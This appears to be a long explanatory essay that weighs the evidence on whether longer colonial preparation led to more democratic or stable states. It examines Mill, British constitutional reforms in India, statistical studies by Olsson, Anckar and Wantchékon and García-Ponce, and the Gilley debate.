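# Whether longer colonial preparation produced more stable or democratic successor states

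## What preparation meant and how its results are measured

Western powers colonized much of the world between the fifteenth and the twentieth centuries, and most of the territories they ruled are now independent states. Olsson (2007), in *On the Institutional Legacy of Mercantilist and Imperialist Colonialism*, counted 143 present-day countries and dependencies with such a past, 98 of which became independent after the Second World War. In the last decades of empire, colonial governments often said they were preparing their subjects for self-government, which would come once more years of rule had made them ready. The general form of this claim, the readiness premise, is that a people should govern itself only after outside rule has prepared it to do so.

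The premise is partly moral, since it concerns who may rule whom, and partly factual. Scholars can test the factual part because foreign rule lasted anywhere from 23 years in Liberia to 513 in Cape Verde, by Olsson's dates. A comparison can show whether the colonies ruled for longer did better. It is much harder to show that longer rule was the cause, and even proof of that would not settle whether a colony that became independent in 1960 would have gained by waiting until 1980.

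### From Mill to Resolution 1514

The classic statement of the premise is John Stuart Mill's *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of his 1861 book on representative government. Mill, an English philosopher, had worked for thirty-five years as an official of the East India Company, the trading corporation that governed much of India until 1858. Of Britain's larger dependencies, he thought the settler colonies of America and Australia were ready for representative government and ought to have it, but India was still far from ready.

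Mill argued that foreign rule over countries like India was legitimate if it did more than any other form of government to carry the people to a higher stage of improvement. He thought a "vigorous despotism" did this best in some societies, because it trained people in whatever they specifically lacked. In others, he thought, people had already learned all that despotism could teach them, and their hope of progress depended on the chance of getting a good despot. He believed that native dynasties produced good despots only rarely and by accident, but that a more advanced nation ought to be able to supply them constantly. He called foreign rulers who did not even aim to improve their subjects "selfish usurpers".

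Mill had grave doubts about the practice, though. He wrote that how to organize foreign rule for its subjects' good was "not understood at all". He argued that foreign officials are slow to learn what any native knows as if by instinct, rely on informants they cannot judge, and tend to trust the servile. He thought making them answerable to the British Parliament was about the worst remedy, because Parliament answers to voters who know nothing of India. Mill therefore gives the main reason to expect long rule to help, but also several reasons it might fail.

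Half a century later the British government made self-government by stages its official policy. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, promised the "gradual development of self-governing institutions" there. *The Announcement of August 20th, 1917* (2011) links this statement to the breakup of the empire. Some members of the House of Lords called the promise a revolution. Another peer, in a 1918 speech recorded in Hansard's *Indian Constitutional Reforms*, thought the word excessive. He argued that no responsible person had ever explicitly denied that self-government was the ultimate aim, but that the declaration settled a question that had been open.

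The preamble to the Government of India Act of 1919, which a peer quoted in the Lords (Hansard, 1935), added a procedure by which India would progress in successive stages, with Parliament alone deciding the time and manner of each. Parliament would base its decisions on the co-operation it received from Indians and on how far it found that "confidence can be reposed in their sense of responsibility". Judging by a speech reported in *India in Parliament and Abroad 1917-19*, Montagu held more bluntly that India would advance step by step as it satisfied the British people that it was ready, and that anyone who granted Home Rule at once was courting disaster. Britain was therefore the only judge of India's readiness, even though it would lose authority if it found India ready.

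The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this whole procedure in Resolution 1514, its declaration on colonial independence of 14 December. The Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the remaining dependent territories, "without any conditions or reservations". Britain did not support the resolution and objected to its emphasis on instant independence for all. The Assembly's position is still compatible with the view that preparation affects how a new state fares. The Congo had become independent from Belgium in June and was already in crisis, and six days after the resolution the Assembly decided to keep it on its agenda.

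### Three things called preparation

People who disagree about whether preparation worked may mean different things by the word. Some mean colonial duration, the number of years between a territory's colonization and its independence. Others mean practice in competitive politics, which researchers can measure by the years of contested elections before independence. Still others mean administrative experience, the years in which local people held senior posts in the civil service and the army. Replacing European officials with local ones is usually called Africanization or, outside Africa, localization.

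Duration is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to what anyone did during those years. Lee and Paine (2017) point out in *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* that European rule was undemocratic almost by definition outside a handful of self-governing settler colonies, and that many of its authoritarian policies began to change only shortly before independence. A colony could spend a century under foreign rule and hold competitive elections only in the last few years.

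Length of colonial rule and degree of local control can rank countries in opposite orders, as Ghana and Bhutan show. Olsson dates the colonization of Ghana from 1482, which gives it 475 years of colonial rule, among the longest totals anywhere. Lee and Paine distinguish a stage of colonial autonomy, in which local leaders ran internal affairs while the colonizer kept defence and foreign policy. They date Ghana's to 1954–57, well under one percent of Olsson's total. Bhutan was a British protectorate for only 37 years, from 1910 to 1947 on Olsson's dates, but had internal autonomy throughout. That autonomy does not imply any practice in elections, because Lee and Paine count a territory as autonomous whether or not voters chose its leaders, and Bhutan's were hereditary kings.

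The form of rule also matters. Under direct rule a colonizer governed through its own officials and courts, and under indirect rule it governed through chiefs or princes. Chiefs had real local authority, but their office gave nobody much practice in running a ministry or accepting defeat in an election. Lee and Paine cite the scholar Mahmood Mamdani for the view that colonial government turned many local leaders into despots. Fifty years of rule through chiefs and fifty years of rule through British magistrates look the same in a table of colonial durations. Olsson also counts protectorates as colonies, as most of the literature does, although protectorates such as Bhutan and Qatar remained at least nominally independent and typically gave up powers such as control of foreign affairs and the right to keep British troops out.

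### Democracy, survival and order

The answer can also depend on which outcome researchers choose to measure. Olsson uses the Polity score, which rates how democratic or autocratic a state's institutions are. It reflects how openly people can compete for power, how leaders come to office and how tightly the constitution binds them. Olsson rescaled the 2002 scores to run from 0 to 100. Australia, Mauritius and Trinidad scored 100, and Qatar scored 0. Only 96 of his 143 countries had ratings. The missing countries include Cape Verde, which spent the longest under colonial rule, and small Caribbean islands such as Barbados.

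Scores in the middle of the Polity scale need careful interpretation because a higher score can accompany less stability. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had a special code for anarchy or interregnum in the original data, and Olsson assigned both a score of 55. Somalia therefore scores 55 points higher than Qatar, but this difference does not show which country was more orderly in 2002.

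The polyarchy index is a newer measure of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. It comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that draws on about 2,500 country experts. The index is especially useful here because it also covers territories under colonial rule. Lee and Paine could therefore compare a colony with the state it later became, whereas Olsson compares different countries in a single year.

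Both indices measure the level of democracy at a given moment. Scholars more interested in whether democracy lasts count democratic spells, which are unbroken periods of democracy in one country, and ask what makes a spell more or less likely to end. A country with democratic government from 1960 to 1966 and again from 1979 to 1983 contributes two spells, of six and four years. Because a country that has never been democratic contributes no spells, a study of survival would miss any feature of colonial rule that kept democracy from ever starting.

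Coups and civil wars are the usual measures of instability, and both are hard to compare before and after independence. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders seize the government. Colonial armies under European generals stayed overwhelmingly loyal to the colonizing country, as Lee and Paine note, while the leaders of new states soon faced a serious threat from their own troops. A low number of coups under colonial rule may therefore reflect the outside power's support for the government rather than the strength of the institutions it was building.

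The difficulty in measuring civil war is deciding which wars to include. Lee and Paine combine wars within a state with those classified as extra-state in the standard dataset, most of which were fought between a colony and its European ruler. They assign each extra-state war to the colony where it was fought. Excluding these wars would record wars of liberation as years of peace and make colonial rule look more peaceful than it was.

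A state can also be stable without being democratic. Olsson compared the Polity score with an index of the rule of law, meaning the security of property and general law and order, and found a U-shaped pattern, with the rule of law weakest in countries with a Polity score of about 51 and stronger towards both ends. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates combined very low democracy scores with fairly good order, and Singapore, which had even better order, departed furthest from the pattern. Olsson is cautious about inferring causation, since the rule of law may itself affect democracy. A colonial power that left behind an orderly autocracy would have produced a stable state but not a democratic one, so a claim that preparation made states "stable and democratic" needs two separate tests.

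### Coefficients and controls

Most of the large comparisons rely on regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to a scatter of points. Suppose each point is a former colony, with its years of colonial rule along the bottom and its democracy score up the side. The slope of the line, called the regression coefficient, is the average difference in score that goes with one more year of rule. In Olsson's simplest model the coefficient is 0.13, so two colonies whose periods of rule differ by a century would differ, on average, by 13 points out of 100. This pattern among countries does not by itself mean that another century of rule would have added 13 points to any one of them.

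A control variable is a characteristic that researchers add to a calculation so that they compare like with like. For example, Europeans colonized many Caribbean islands early and held them for a long time. Trinidad was a colony for 370 years, by Olsson's dates, and has a perfect democracy score. But islands tend to be more democratic than mainland countries, perhaps for reasons unrelated to empire, so some of their advantage could be mistaken for an effect of long rule. Controlling for whether a country is an island in effect compares islands with islands and mainland countries with mainland countries. Researchers can control only for characteristics that someone has thought of and measured.

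### When colonial rule began

Any measure of colonial duration depends on the start date chosen. The end date is usually easy to establish. Olsson dates the start from when Western colonizers became the major political power in a region, which is sometimes hundreds of years before anyone formally declared a colony.

Olsson dates colonial rule in India from 1750, reasoning that the campaigns of Robert Clive, the East India Company's commander, made the Company the strongest power on the subcontinent. That gives 197 years of colonial rule before independence in 1947. Counting from 1858, when the British Crown took over the government, gives only 89. The Portuguese had trading posts in India early in the sixteenth century, and counting from then gives more than 400. At 0.13 points a year, choosing 1750 rather than 1858 alone changes India's predicted democracy score by 14 points. The choice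 of 1750 is also imprecise, since Olsson uses 1757 for Bangladesh, which was part of the same colonial territory.

Sri Lanka raises a different problem, since the Portuguese, the Dutch and the British ruled there in turn. Olsson counts 329 years of colonial rule, starting in 1619, when the Portuguese annexed the kingdom of Jaffna. Counting only the last long-term ruler, Britain, gives 152 years. The longer count is appropriate if contact with any kind of Western rule prepares a country, and the shorter one if British courts and legislatures do.

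Olsson acknowledges that West Africa is the hardest case, because centuries passed between the first contact with Europeans and the Scramble of the 1880s, when European powers divided up the continent. He dates Ghana's 475 years from a single Portuguese castle on the coast, at Elmina, because it changed trade and the balance of power in the interior. Counting from the Scramble would give Ghana about 75 years. For Niger, he starts in 1922, when the French set up a regular colonial administration, which gives 38 years. Applying that test to Ghana would remove most of its 475 years.

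Such errors are probably not random, so they may not simply pull an estimated coefficient towards zero, as random errors mostly would. Many of the doubtful cases are coasts and islands where Europeans traded and built forts long before they governed any interior. A high count of years in these places may reflect a long history of commerce more than of government.

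## The case that long rule prepared colonies for self-government

The best evidence that long foreign rule can prepare a country for democracy comes from the British Empire. In 1987 the American political scientist Myron Weiner observed that every country of at least a million people that had emerged from colonial rule since the Second World War and had "continuous democratic experience" was a former British colony. So were almost all the smaller countries with the same record. *Democratisation and the British Empire* (Owen 2019) quotes this observation as part of a puzzle about how government by outsiders could lead to self-government.

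Weiner called the British method "tutelary democracy", meaning democracy learned under a guardian. In his account, Britain built courts and a civil service that governed by fixed rules and took in more and more local staff. It also let educated local people compete in elections for a limited share of power. By the time Britain left, the new rulers had some experience of running a state and winning votes.

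The theory was attractive because it explained democracies that other theories did not. A century ago, every democracy was in Western Europe or in a country that Western Europeans had settled (Lee and Paine 2024, *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship*). India and Jamaica have now been democracies for more than half a century, despite lacking many of the usual prerequisites. According to a Hoover Institution history of democratization, the world had only about 40 democracies in 1974. Its examples from Asia and Africa are India, Sri Lanka and Botswana, all formerly under British rule.

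British rule alone could not be the explanation, because many of Britain's African colonies soon became military or one-party states. Huntington (1984), in *Will More Countries Become Democratic?*, suggested that the length of British rule made the difference. Britain had governed most of its African territories only since the late nineteenth century, and they did little better after independence than the African colonies of other powers. In 1988 the American political scientist Larry Diamond likewise contrasted Britain's African colonies, which it had ruled briefly, with India and Jamaica, which it had ruled for much longer.

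Jamaica and Uganda, which both became independent from Britain in 1962, fit this view closely. Britain had held Jamaica for 307 years, since 1655, and Uganda for only 68, since 1894. Jamaica has stayed democratic, while Uganda is one of Lee and Paine's examples of a country where democratic competition collapsed soon after independence. But the two also differed in ways unrelated to the length of British rule. Uganda, unlike Jamaica, contained several old kingdoms, and the largest of them, Buganda, came into armed conflict with the central government in 1966.

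### What the extra years were supposed to do

Longer colonial rule can help only through what happens during it. According to Owen, the dominant explanation is that Britain handed power to people who were already used to elections and had served in "training ground" legislatures. In India, the British introduced elected municipal councils and rural district boards in 1882. Ten years later they let these bodies nominate a minority of the provincial councils' members, and in 1909 they gave up the officials' majorities on those councils.

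By 1947, Indian politicians had been contesting seats of some kind for 65 years. Winners learned how government worked and, as Owen points out, shared the blame for its unpopular decisions. Losers could learn that another election would follow, which is a good reason to accept defeat. Learning this takes several elections, which is a reason to expect a longer period of rule to help. Owen argues that the British introduced elections to strengthen their hold on India, but politicians could learn to win votes in a council even if its founders had no interest in democracy.

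Britain ruled Jamaica for 307 years, but the colony fits this explanation less well than one might expect. Most Jamaican adults could not vote until 1944, so they had no practice in elections for much of that time. The planters had an elected House of Assembly, but it abolished itself in 1866. According to Owen, its members preferred a governor appointed from London to answering to a growing electorate of black smallholders.

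In *Politics of the Developing Nations* (1964), Fred von der Mehden gave more weight to the state that Britain left behind, especially its trained bureaucracy and shared official language. A new government that can collect taxes and pay its teachers is more likely to survive a crisis such as a bad harvest. A common language lets legislators from different regions debate in one chamber and lets officials serve anywhere in the country. Both take a long time to create, since a child who starts school under colonial rule needs decades to reach a senior post. But an efficient bureaucracy is just as useful to a dictator, so the argument for long rule is stronger for stability than for democracy. The record of colonial civil services is also uneven.

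Owen's account of the British inheritance also includes independent courts, armies under civilian control, and parliamentary constitutions, which encourage broader-based governments than presidential ones do. A constitution takes months to write, so it cannot explain why centuries of rule would be better than decades. Judges' independence and soldiers' obedience more plausibly depend on long habit. Yet India and Pakistan divided one colonial army and one legal system between them in 1947, and Pakistan had its first military coup in 1958. Britain conquered much of what became West Pakistan only in the 1840s, which might explain the difference, but East Bengal, also part of Pakistan, had been under British control for as long as almost anywhere in India.

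In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argue that British rule helped democracy in the Caribbean more by restraining local planters than by teaching self-government. They compared the British Caribbean with Central America, where plantation owners also wanted cheap labour and had every reason to suppress unions. The Central American owners could use the state to do so. In the British islands, the British government had the final say over the police and the law, and it had its own interests and did not always side with the planters. After a wave of strikes and riots in the 1930s, unions and their allied parties had room to organize, and by independence the local elite could no longer crush them.

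This argument requires only that an outside power kept local elites from controlling the state during the decades when unions and parties were forming. That power need not have ruled for three centuries or supported labour; during the Second World War, the colonial government interned Alexander Bustamante, Jamaica's best-known union leader, for 17 months. If the argument is right, Jamaica became democratic partly because Britain prevented elite control during its last thirty years there, and its earlier rule matters much less.

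### How many British colonies succeeded

Weiner started with the countries where democracy had succeeded and looked back to see who had ruled them. All of those countries could be former British colonies even if most British colonies had failed to become lasting democracies. Testing whether British rule made colonies democratic requires knowing what share of them became democracies and stayed that way. Zehra Arat, a political scientist who studied democracy in developing countries, made this objection in 1991, noting that almost half of Britain's former colonies had never tried democracy.

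*Democracy as a Westminster Heritage* (Anckar 2011) gives a fuller count, covering all 54 territories that left British control after the Second World War. It uses ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organization. Since the ratings began in 1972, 17 of the 54 (about 31 percent) had always or almost always been democracies, 23 (about 43 percent) had always or almost always been non-democracies, and 14 fell in between. Anckar concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that democracy was a central part of Britain's legacy overall.

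Even so, 31 percent might be a good result if the colonies of other empires did much worse, and among countries of more than a million people, Weiner found no successes outside the British Empire. Suppose, for illustration, that his list had six countries and that half of all eligible new states had been British. If the colonizer made no difference, the chance that all six would be British is one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64, so luck is not a very good explanation. But the calculation doesn't separate the effect of British rule from that of anything else the six countries had in common.

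Anckar also found that differences among the former British colonies were associated with the size of the state, its modernization and its geography, and that colonies with a long British presence were particularly well equipped to become stable democracies. This supports Huntington, but several of these advantages tend to occur together. A small Caribbean island is likely to have had both a long British presence and a favourable size and location, so a count of successes cannot show which of them mattered. Researchers have used statistical tests of duration to try to separate their effects.

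Huntington's version has the important merit of being testable. It implies that long-ruled colonies should do better than briefly ruled ones, which could turn out to be false. Owen complains that people sometimes credit Britain's presence when democracy survives and blame its departure when democracy collapses. No outcome could count against a theory used that way.

Weiner's "every" is now out of date. Namibia, formerly ruled by Germany and then South Africa, became independent in 1990, and Timor-Leste followed in 2002, after centuries under Portugal and 24 years of Indonesian occupation. Both have more than a million people and have held competitive elections ever since, and Freedom House rated both "free" in its 2025 report. Timor-Leste might still support the case for long rule in general, although Portugal was itself a dictatorship for almost all of its last fifty years there. The best-known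 British successes have mostly lasted. The same report rated Botswana, Jamaica, Mauritius, and Trinidad and Tobago "free", but Sri Lanka and India only "partly free".

### The dispute over India

India is the most important case because it has far more people than all the other countries on the list combined. Its democracy was interrupted from 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency, jailed her opponents, censored the press and postponed elections. She then called an election, lost it and left office. Someone who believes colonial rule taught democracy could reasonably take this as a sign of strong democratic habits.

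The current dispute began in 2021, when Freedom House lowered India from "free" to "partly free", citing pressure on critics of the government and attacks on Muslims. India's government rejected the report as misleading and incorrect. Also in 2021, V-Dem, the project behind the polyarchy index, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections but lacks enough of the freedoms that make them fair. V-Dem kept India in that category in its 2025 report, while the Economist Intelligence Unit still rated it a "flawed democracy" in its index for 2024.

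Some of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for democracy. V-Dem requires a polyarchy score above 0.5, so two countries with nearly the same score can get different labels. Critics of the downgrades add that such ratings rely heavily on expert judgment, and that the governing party's loss of its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election is hard to reconcile with an ordinary autocracy. But a government can lose seats in an election that is still unfair to its opponents, so the 2024 result does not settle whether the country is a democracy.

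Whichever label is right, India remains good evidence that a poor country can keep democratic government for decades after colonial rule. A decline that began some seventy years after independence is a poor measure of how well Britain prepared the country. But by the same reasoning, Britain deserves less credit as the decades pass, and India has now held elections as an independent country for longer than it held limited ones under British rule.

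### Gilley's defence of colonial rule

The best-known recent defence is *The Case for Colonialism* (2017), by Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University. It extends beyond Britain and argues that Western colonialism in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries generally benefited the people under it and that most of them accepted it as legitimate. After *Third World Quarterly* published the article, fifteen of the journal's thirty-four editorial board members resigned, and the journal withdrew the article following threats of violence against its editor. *Academic Questions* republished it in 2018.

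Gilley puts state capacity ahead of elections. He writes that the ability to govern effectively "cannot be conjured out of thin air", and that a nationalist generation forced "sudden decolonization" on populations whose states were too weak for it. He cites a 1996 World Bank report that found most African countries had more capacity at independence than they had thirty years later. He also recommends that some countries invite Western powers back to run parts of their governments.

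Gilley's main example is Guinea-Bissau, which fought Portugal from 1963 until its independence in 1974. Rice production fell from a peak of 182,000 tons under the Portuguese to about 80,000 tons in 1980. Life expectancy rose by 0.73 years per year in the late colonial period, but by only 0.3 a year from independence to 2015. These losses are serious, but they are weak evidence that the country needed longer preparation, because they followed a war that Gilley says displaced a quarter of the population, and then a one-party state. Portugal was also fighting to prevent independence, not preparing the country for it, so another twenty years of the same policy might have prolonged the war.

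Khan (2017), in *The Case Against "The Case For Colonialism"*, disputes that independence was "sudden". She traces Indian calls for independence to the 1840s, the Indonesian movement to 1908 and Algerian demands to the First World War. Those dates show that independence should have surprised nobody, but they do not refute Gilley's claim that new states were unready, because a long campaign can still end in a hurried handover. Khan addresses that claim more directly by arguing that new states struggled with the bureaucracies they inherited because of scarce resources, refugees, internal divisions and external threats, rather than because their leaders did not know how to govern. If she is right, more training would have left many of their problems unsolved.

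The historian Martin Klein objected that colonial officials talked about preparing Africans for self-government but did not do much about it. In *The Case for Colonialism: A Response to My Critics*, Gilley (2021) answers that "not much" is too vague a standard. He also argues that being a colony was enough to spread democratic norms, laws and institutions, whatever officials did. If democracy spread without deliberate preparation, however, the colonial power had no special knowledge of when a people was ready, which greatly weakens its claim to decide the date of independence.

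Gilley cites Olsson's work on 143 former colonies as evidence. But Olsson compares former colonies with one another, so his results cannot show what would have happened without colonial rule. Gilley fairly makes the same objection to research cited by one of his critics, Brandon Kendhammer, a political scientist whose reply in the *Washington Post* appears in Africa Is Country's *The Third World Quarterly debacle* (2017). Kendhammer had written that virtually no studies find colonial rule an effective way to create long-term prosperity and stability. Gilley objected that the work Kendhammer cited, by Matthew Lange, compares only British colonies and does not compare colonialism with its absence.

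The other main study Gilley cites, by the Danish political scientist Jacob Hariri, does include countries that escaped colonization, and finds them more autocratic. But Hariri traces their autocracy to strong early states, which also helped them resist conquest. The countries that Europeans never colonized therefore already differed from the others before colonization began.

Other writers side with Gilley. Walsh (2022), in *Ideology and Intolerance*, reviewed the literature on British colonies and found that most of it supports him on their economic, health, civil-rights and democratic advances. Defenders disagree about which part of British rule was beneficial. Matthews, in *In Defence of Empire*, praises indirect rule for leaving local institutions room to adapt, while Gilley describes Lange's research as linking indirect rule with worse outcomes. Matthews also uses Hong Kong, Singapore,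 Botswana and Barbados to illustrate the institutions Britain left behind. All four had orderly administrations, but only Botswana and Barbados are established democracies.

Gilley has since applied the argument to current politics. His publication list at Portland State University includes *The Case for MAGA Imperialism* (September 2025) and *Doing Colonialism Well in Venezuela* (January 2026). In *Return of the White Man's Burden*, Attia (2026) replies that today's advocates of empire, like earlier ones, justify themselves by promising to uplift peoples they regard as inferior.

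In June 2026 Gilley restated the historical case in *The American Way of Christian Empire*, an essay for the magazine *American Reformer*. He writes that former colonies still have a developmental advantage, and cites a 2009 study by the economists James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote. The study compares the incomes of islands, so it is evidence about prosperity and not about self-government. Gilley also writes that the costs of empire had exhausted the European powers, and that they left as soon as any local revolt broke out. If so, they probably would not have paid for another generation of careful preparation, however unready a colony was, which makes it harder to argue that colonies should have waited longer.

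## The case that colonial rule was no school for democracy

Owen accepts the statistical evidence that democracy has survived unusually often in Britain's former colonies, and more often the longer Britain ruled them. But he doubts that colonial elections and councils explain much of this, because the British designed them to strengthen their own government and kept its most important decisions out of voters' control. Other critics go further and argue that colonial rule trained people in autocracy. If they are right, longer rule should have left a colony less prepared for democracy.

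### What the elections were for

In the last quarter of the nineteenth century, the government of India wanted more land revenue to pay for its army and administration. Raising it meant interfering more in village economies, which risked unrest. Officials had usually worked through "natural leaders" whom they appointed to local boards, but Owen argues that these men were now too remote from the people who would have to pay. Elections were a good way to find replacements, since candidates compete on their ability to persuade others. Elections also brought opponents into the open, where officials could watch them and influence their demands.

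The voting rules kept those opponents divided. Each reform of Indian elections let more people vote but made a national majority harder to assemble. A British member of parliament can claim to speak for everyone in a constituency, but in India the reforms of 1909 gave Muslims and large landowners separate electorates and reserved seats, while universities and business interests chose members indirectly. Someone elected by landowners could speak only for landowners, so the colonial government was the only body claiming to speak for the whole country. In 1919 the British gave separate seats to Sikhs, Indian Christians, Anglo-Indians and Europeans, and in 1935 they added industrial workers, tribal communities and the lowest castes.

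No election result could change who governed India. Before 1909, members of the central legislature could not question the finance member about the budget. The Government of India Act of 1935 put Indian ministers in charge of the provinces, but provincial legislatures could not replace the executive. They could only refuse to supply ministers, in which case the Governor ruled without them. Independent India kept a version of this power in its constitution, and national governments have used it more than a hundred times to take over a state's government. Indian politicians therefore had decades of practice in campaigning but little in handing over power after a defeat, the part of democracy most central to Weiner's theory of tutelage.

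Owen also thinks the British tests of readiness were nearly impossible to pass. Indian politicians had to show that they had wide support and did politics in a recognizably British way. Lawyers who formed committees and passed resolutions looked British enough, but officials dismissed them as an unrepresentative minority. Leaders with larger followings often won them through religion, caste and landlords' hold over tenants, which British liberals took as a sign that India was not ready. Failing such a test was poor evidence that Indians could not run a democracy.

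In Africa after 1945 the British were again selective about when people could vote. Africans in Nyasaland and Northern Rhodesia would probably have voted against joining a federation with white-ruled Southern Rhodesia, so officials held "consultations" instead of a vote. Once Britain wanted to leave quickly, it needed successors who could hold a country together, and in Owen's view that became its only condition for self-government. Kwame Nkrumah went almost directly from prison to leading the Gold Coast's elected ministers in 1951. The British had found that they needed him, though the colony was no readier for self-government than when he was jailed.

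### Habits of command

In *The end of the post-colonial state in Africa?* (2004), the American political scientist Crawford Young describes how new African states took over the practices, routines and mentalities of colonial government. Their rulers used these to build a more ambitious monopoly of power, which they justified by the need for development. This monopoly turned into autocracy based on patronage. According to Nicolas Van de Walle's review of Young's 1994 book on the African colonial state, Young argued there that colonial political structures strongly shaped present-day institutions and helped cause the continent's crisis.

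Such habits could easily pass from one government to the next. A colonial district officer answered to his superiors, not to the people of the district. He could order them to pay a tax or build a road, and was likely to treat organized opposition as a threat to public order. The clerks and politicians who took over his office had seen little of any other kind of government. But nearly all African colonies had officers like this, so the inheritance cannot by itself explain why Botswana stayed democratic and Uganda did not. Young also thought that the label "post-colonial" was losing its relevance by the 1990s, which implies that the inheritance weakens with time.

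In parts of West Africa, additional years of British rule left Africans with less administrative experience. Ruth First, a South African journalist and scholar of Africa's military coups, wrote that the Gold Coast was well on the way to having its own African civil service in the second half of the nineteenth century. By 1890 the British had begun pushing educated Africans out of positions of command, and as late as the 1930s they were cutting the African share of senior posts in West Africa.

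Mamdani's *Citizen and Subject* (1996) explains in more detail how colonial rule could have created autocrats. At the start of his conclusion, he rejects the argument that Europe left its work in Africa half finished because colonialism had less than a century to transplant the rule of law, which took centuries to develop in Europe. He objects that this argument ignores how colonial governments ruled, and notes that it leads to a case for recolonizing Africa.

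In Mamdani's account, the colonial state had two tiers. White officials at the centre supervised a Native Authority for each recognized tribe, made up of chiefs with official backing. The chiefs governed the peasants under customary law, which covered access to land as well as family matters. They also combined powers that a democracy keeps apart, so a farmer who objected to a chief's order might have to complain to the same chief.

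Britain banned the use of force in its colonies after the First World War, and France did so after the Second, but the bans did not apply to Native Authorities. Force was legitimate if it was customary, and whatever a customary authority ordered was customary by definition. When officials wanted to impose farming or development measures on unwilling peasants, they left the compulsion to the chiefs where they could. Mamdani calls this system of indirect rule "decentralized despotism" because it subjected people to custom as state-appointed chiefs defined it. He considers direct rule a form of despotism too, since it denied people rights on the basis of race.

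Most new governments ended racial privilege in the towns but left the chiefs' powers alone. Mamdani thinks this made national elections dangerous, because the winner would also appoint the chiefs and control the countryside through them. More radical governments abolished the chiefs but used party officials and bureaucrats to force development on the peasants from the centre.

This argument concerns the method of rule more than its length. Chiefs may well have become more entrenched with every decade, so another twenty years of indirect rule could have done harm. But Britain's Caribbean islands had no such chiefs, and British officials governed most Indians directly, so the theory does not imply that long rule always leads to autocracy. It might help explain why the briefly ruled African colonies did worse. Mamdani believes that Europeans learned to rule through custom in India and Indochina,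 and applied the lesson most fully in Africa because they colonized it last. *The Making of the Essential Mamdani* warns against detaching his concepts from the African debates that produced them, which is a good reason not to treat them as a theory of all empires.

Within Africa, Botswana is a difficult case for the theory because it kept its chiefs and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. But in 1970 its government transferred control of tribal land from the chiefs to land boards, removing one of the powers that most concerned Mamdani.

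In Olsson's simplest comparison, countries with longer colonial rule had somewhat higher democracy scores, which is a more basic problem for the broader claim that longer rule taught more autocracy. Habits of command may still have done damage, but if so, something else must have outweighed it in the colonies Europeans held longest.

### Learning democracy by opposing empire

Owen suggests that democracy may have survived in former British colonies partly because people learned it by fighting the British. Boycotts and strikes needed large numbers of ordinary people, many of them poor, to take part. In Mohandas Gandhi's campaigns, anyone could defy the government by making salt without paying the tax or by spinning cotton at home. Owen thinks this kind of resistance taught people to question authority and left behind a right to protest that even authoritarian successor governments found hard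 to disown.

Owen is less hopeful about nationalism, because nationalists demanded unity and had little patience with minorities or defectors. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, adopted disciplinary rules to keep its mass following under its leaders' control. People could therefore learn both protest and obedience from the same movement. Owen does not measure which lesson was stronger or compare colonies with more protest to those with less.

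Wantchékon and García-Ponce (2014), in *Critical Junctures*, compared 49 African countries to see whether those whose people had fought colonial rule mainly through urban protest later became more democratic than those that had experienced a rural insurgency. They counted a country as an insurgency case if, between 1900 and independence, it had at least one anti-colonial revolt that began in the countryside or on the periphery, aimed at independence or a change of regime, used guerrilla tactics, and caused at least 1,000 deaths.

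About 43 percent of the countries qualified as insurgency countries, including Kenya, Cameroon and Madagascar. Wantchékon and García-Ponce classed the rest, such as Ghana and Senegal, as urban protest countries, judging that movements there had relied mainly on demonstrations and other non-violent methods. They then averaged each country's democracy ratings for 1991 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 1. After controls for geography and colonial history, the insurgency countries scored 0.21 lower on Polity and 0.20 lower on Freedom House's ratings. These gaps are large, since the African averages were only 0.50 and 0.39. They remained when the researchers left out any single country, including Algeria, which had both guerrilla war and mass urban protest.

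Societies with less democratic traditions might have been more likely both to take up arms and to become autocracies later, which would create a misleading link between insurgency and autocracy. To deal with this, Wantchékon and García-Ponce used mountains as an instrument, a variable that isolates a cause because it affects the outcome only through that cause. Guerrillas can hide in mountains, and the mountains were there before colonial rule. A country twice as mountainous as another was about 15 percentage points more likely to have had an insurgency.

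The researchers then used only the differences in insurgency that terrain could predict, and again found less democracy in the insurgency countries. The gap is 0.24 on Polity and 0.29 on Freedom House's ratings in the text of their 2014 draft, but 0.28 and 0.41 in its table. They also compared how much each country changed after the Cold War ended, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same. The insurgency countries fell behind the others by a further 0.14 to 0.18.

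Wantchékon and García-Ponce attribute these gaps to political habits. They found no significant difference between the two groups in constraints on rulers before 1990, but the insurgency countries had almost seven times as many years of civil war. In surveys covering 18 countries, people in insurgency countries were 6 percentage points more likely to say that violence is sometimes necessary in politics, and 8 or 9 points more likely to approve of one-party rule. *Critical Junctures (2024)*, the version published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, also favours habits as the explanation.

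The use of mountains is open to doubt because they could affect democracy in other ways, such as by sheltering rebels after independence. Wantchékon and García-Ponce found no significant link between terrain and later income or ethnic diversity, but a test on 42 or 43 countries could easily miss one. They did find that civil wars were more likely to start in mountainous African countries between 1960 and 1999, but this link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for anti-colonial insurgencies. They took this as a sign that mountains promoted later wars mostly through the earlier insurgencies. By their own calculation, the Polity result stops being statistically significant if about a quarter of terrain's effect on democracy does not come through those insurgencies. Their main illustration also gets the terrain backwards. They contrast the guerrilla war in Guinea-Bissau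 with the same party's peaceful campaign in "the flat terrain of Cape Verde", but Cape Verde has a volcano 2,829 metres high and Guinea-Bissau is mostly low plain.

Some of the supporting estimates are too unstable to rely on. The comparison includes only 29 countries. With only geographic controls, insurgency countries have an estimated 1.3 times or so as many attempted coups in the 1960s as the others. Adding controls for colonial history raises the estimate to about 183 times, which is not believable. The draft also counts Lesotho as part of South Africa and Djibouti as part of Somalia, although colonial powers governed both as separate territories.

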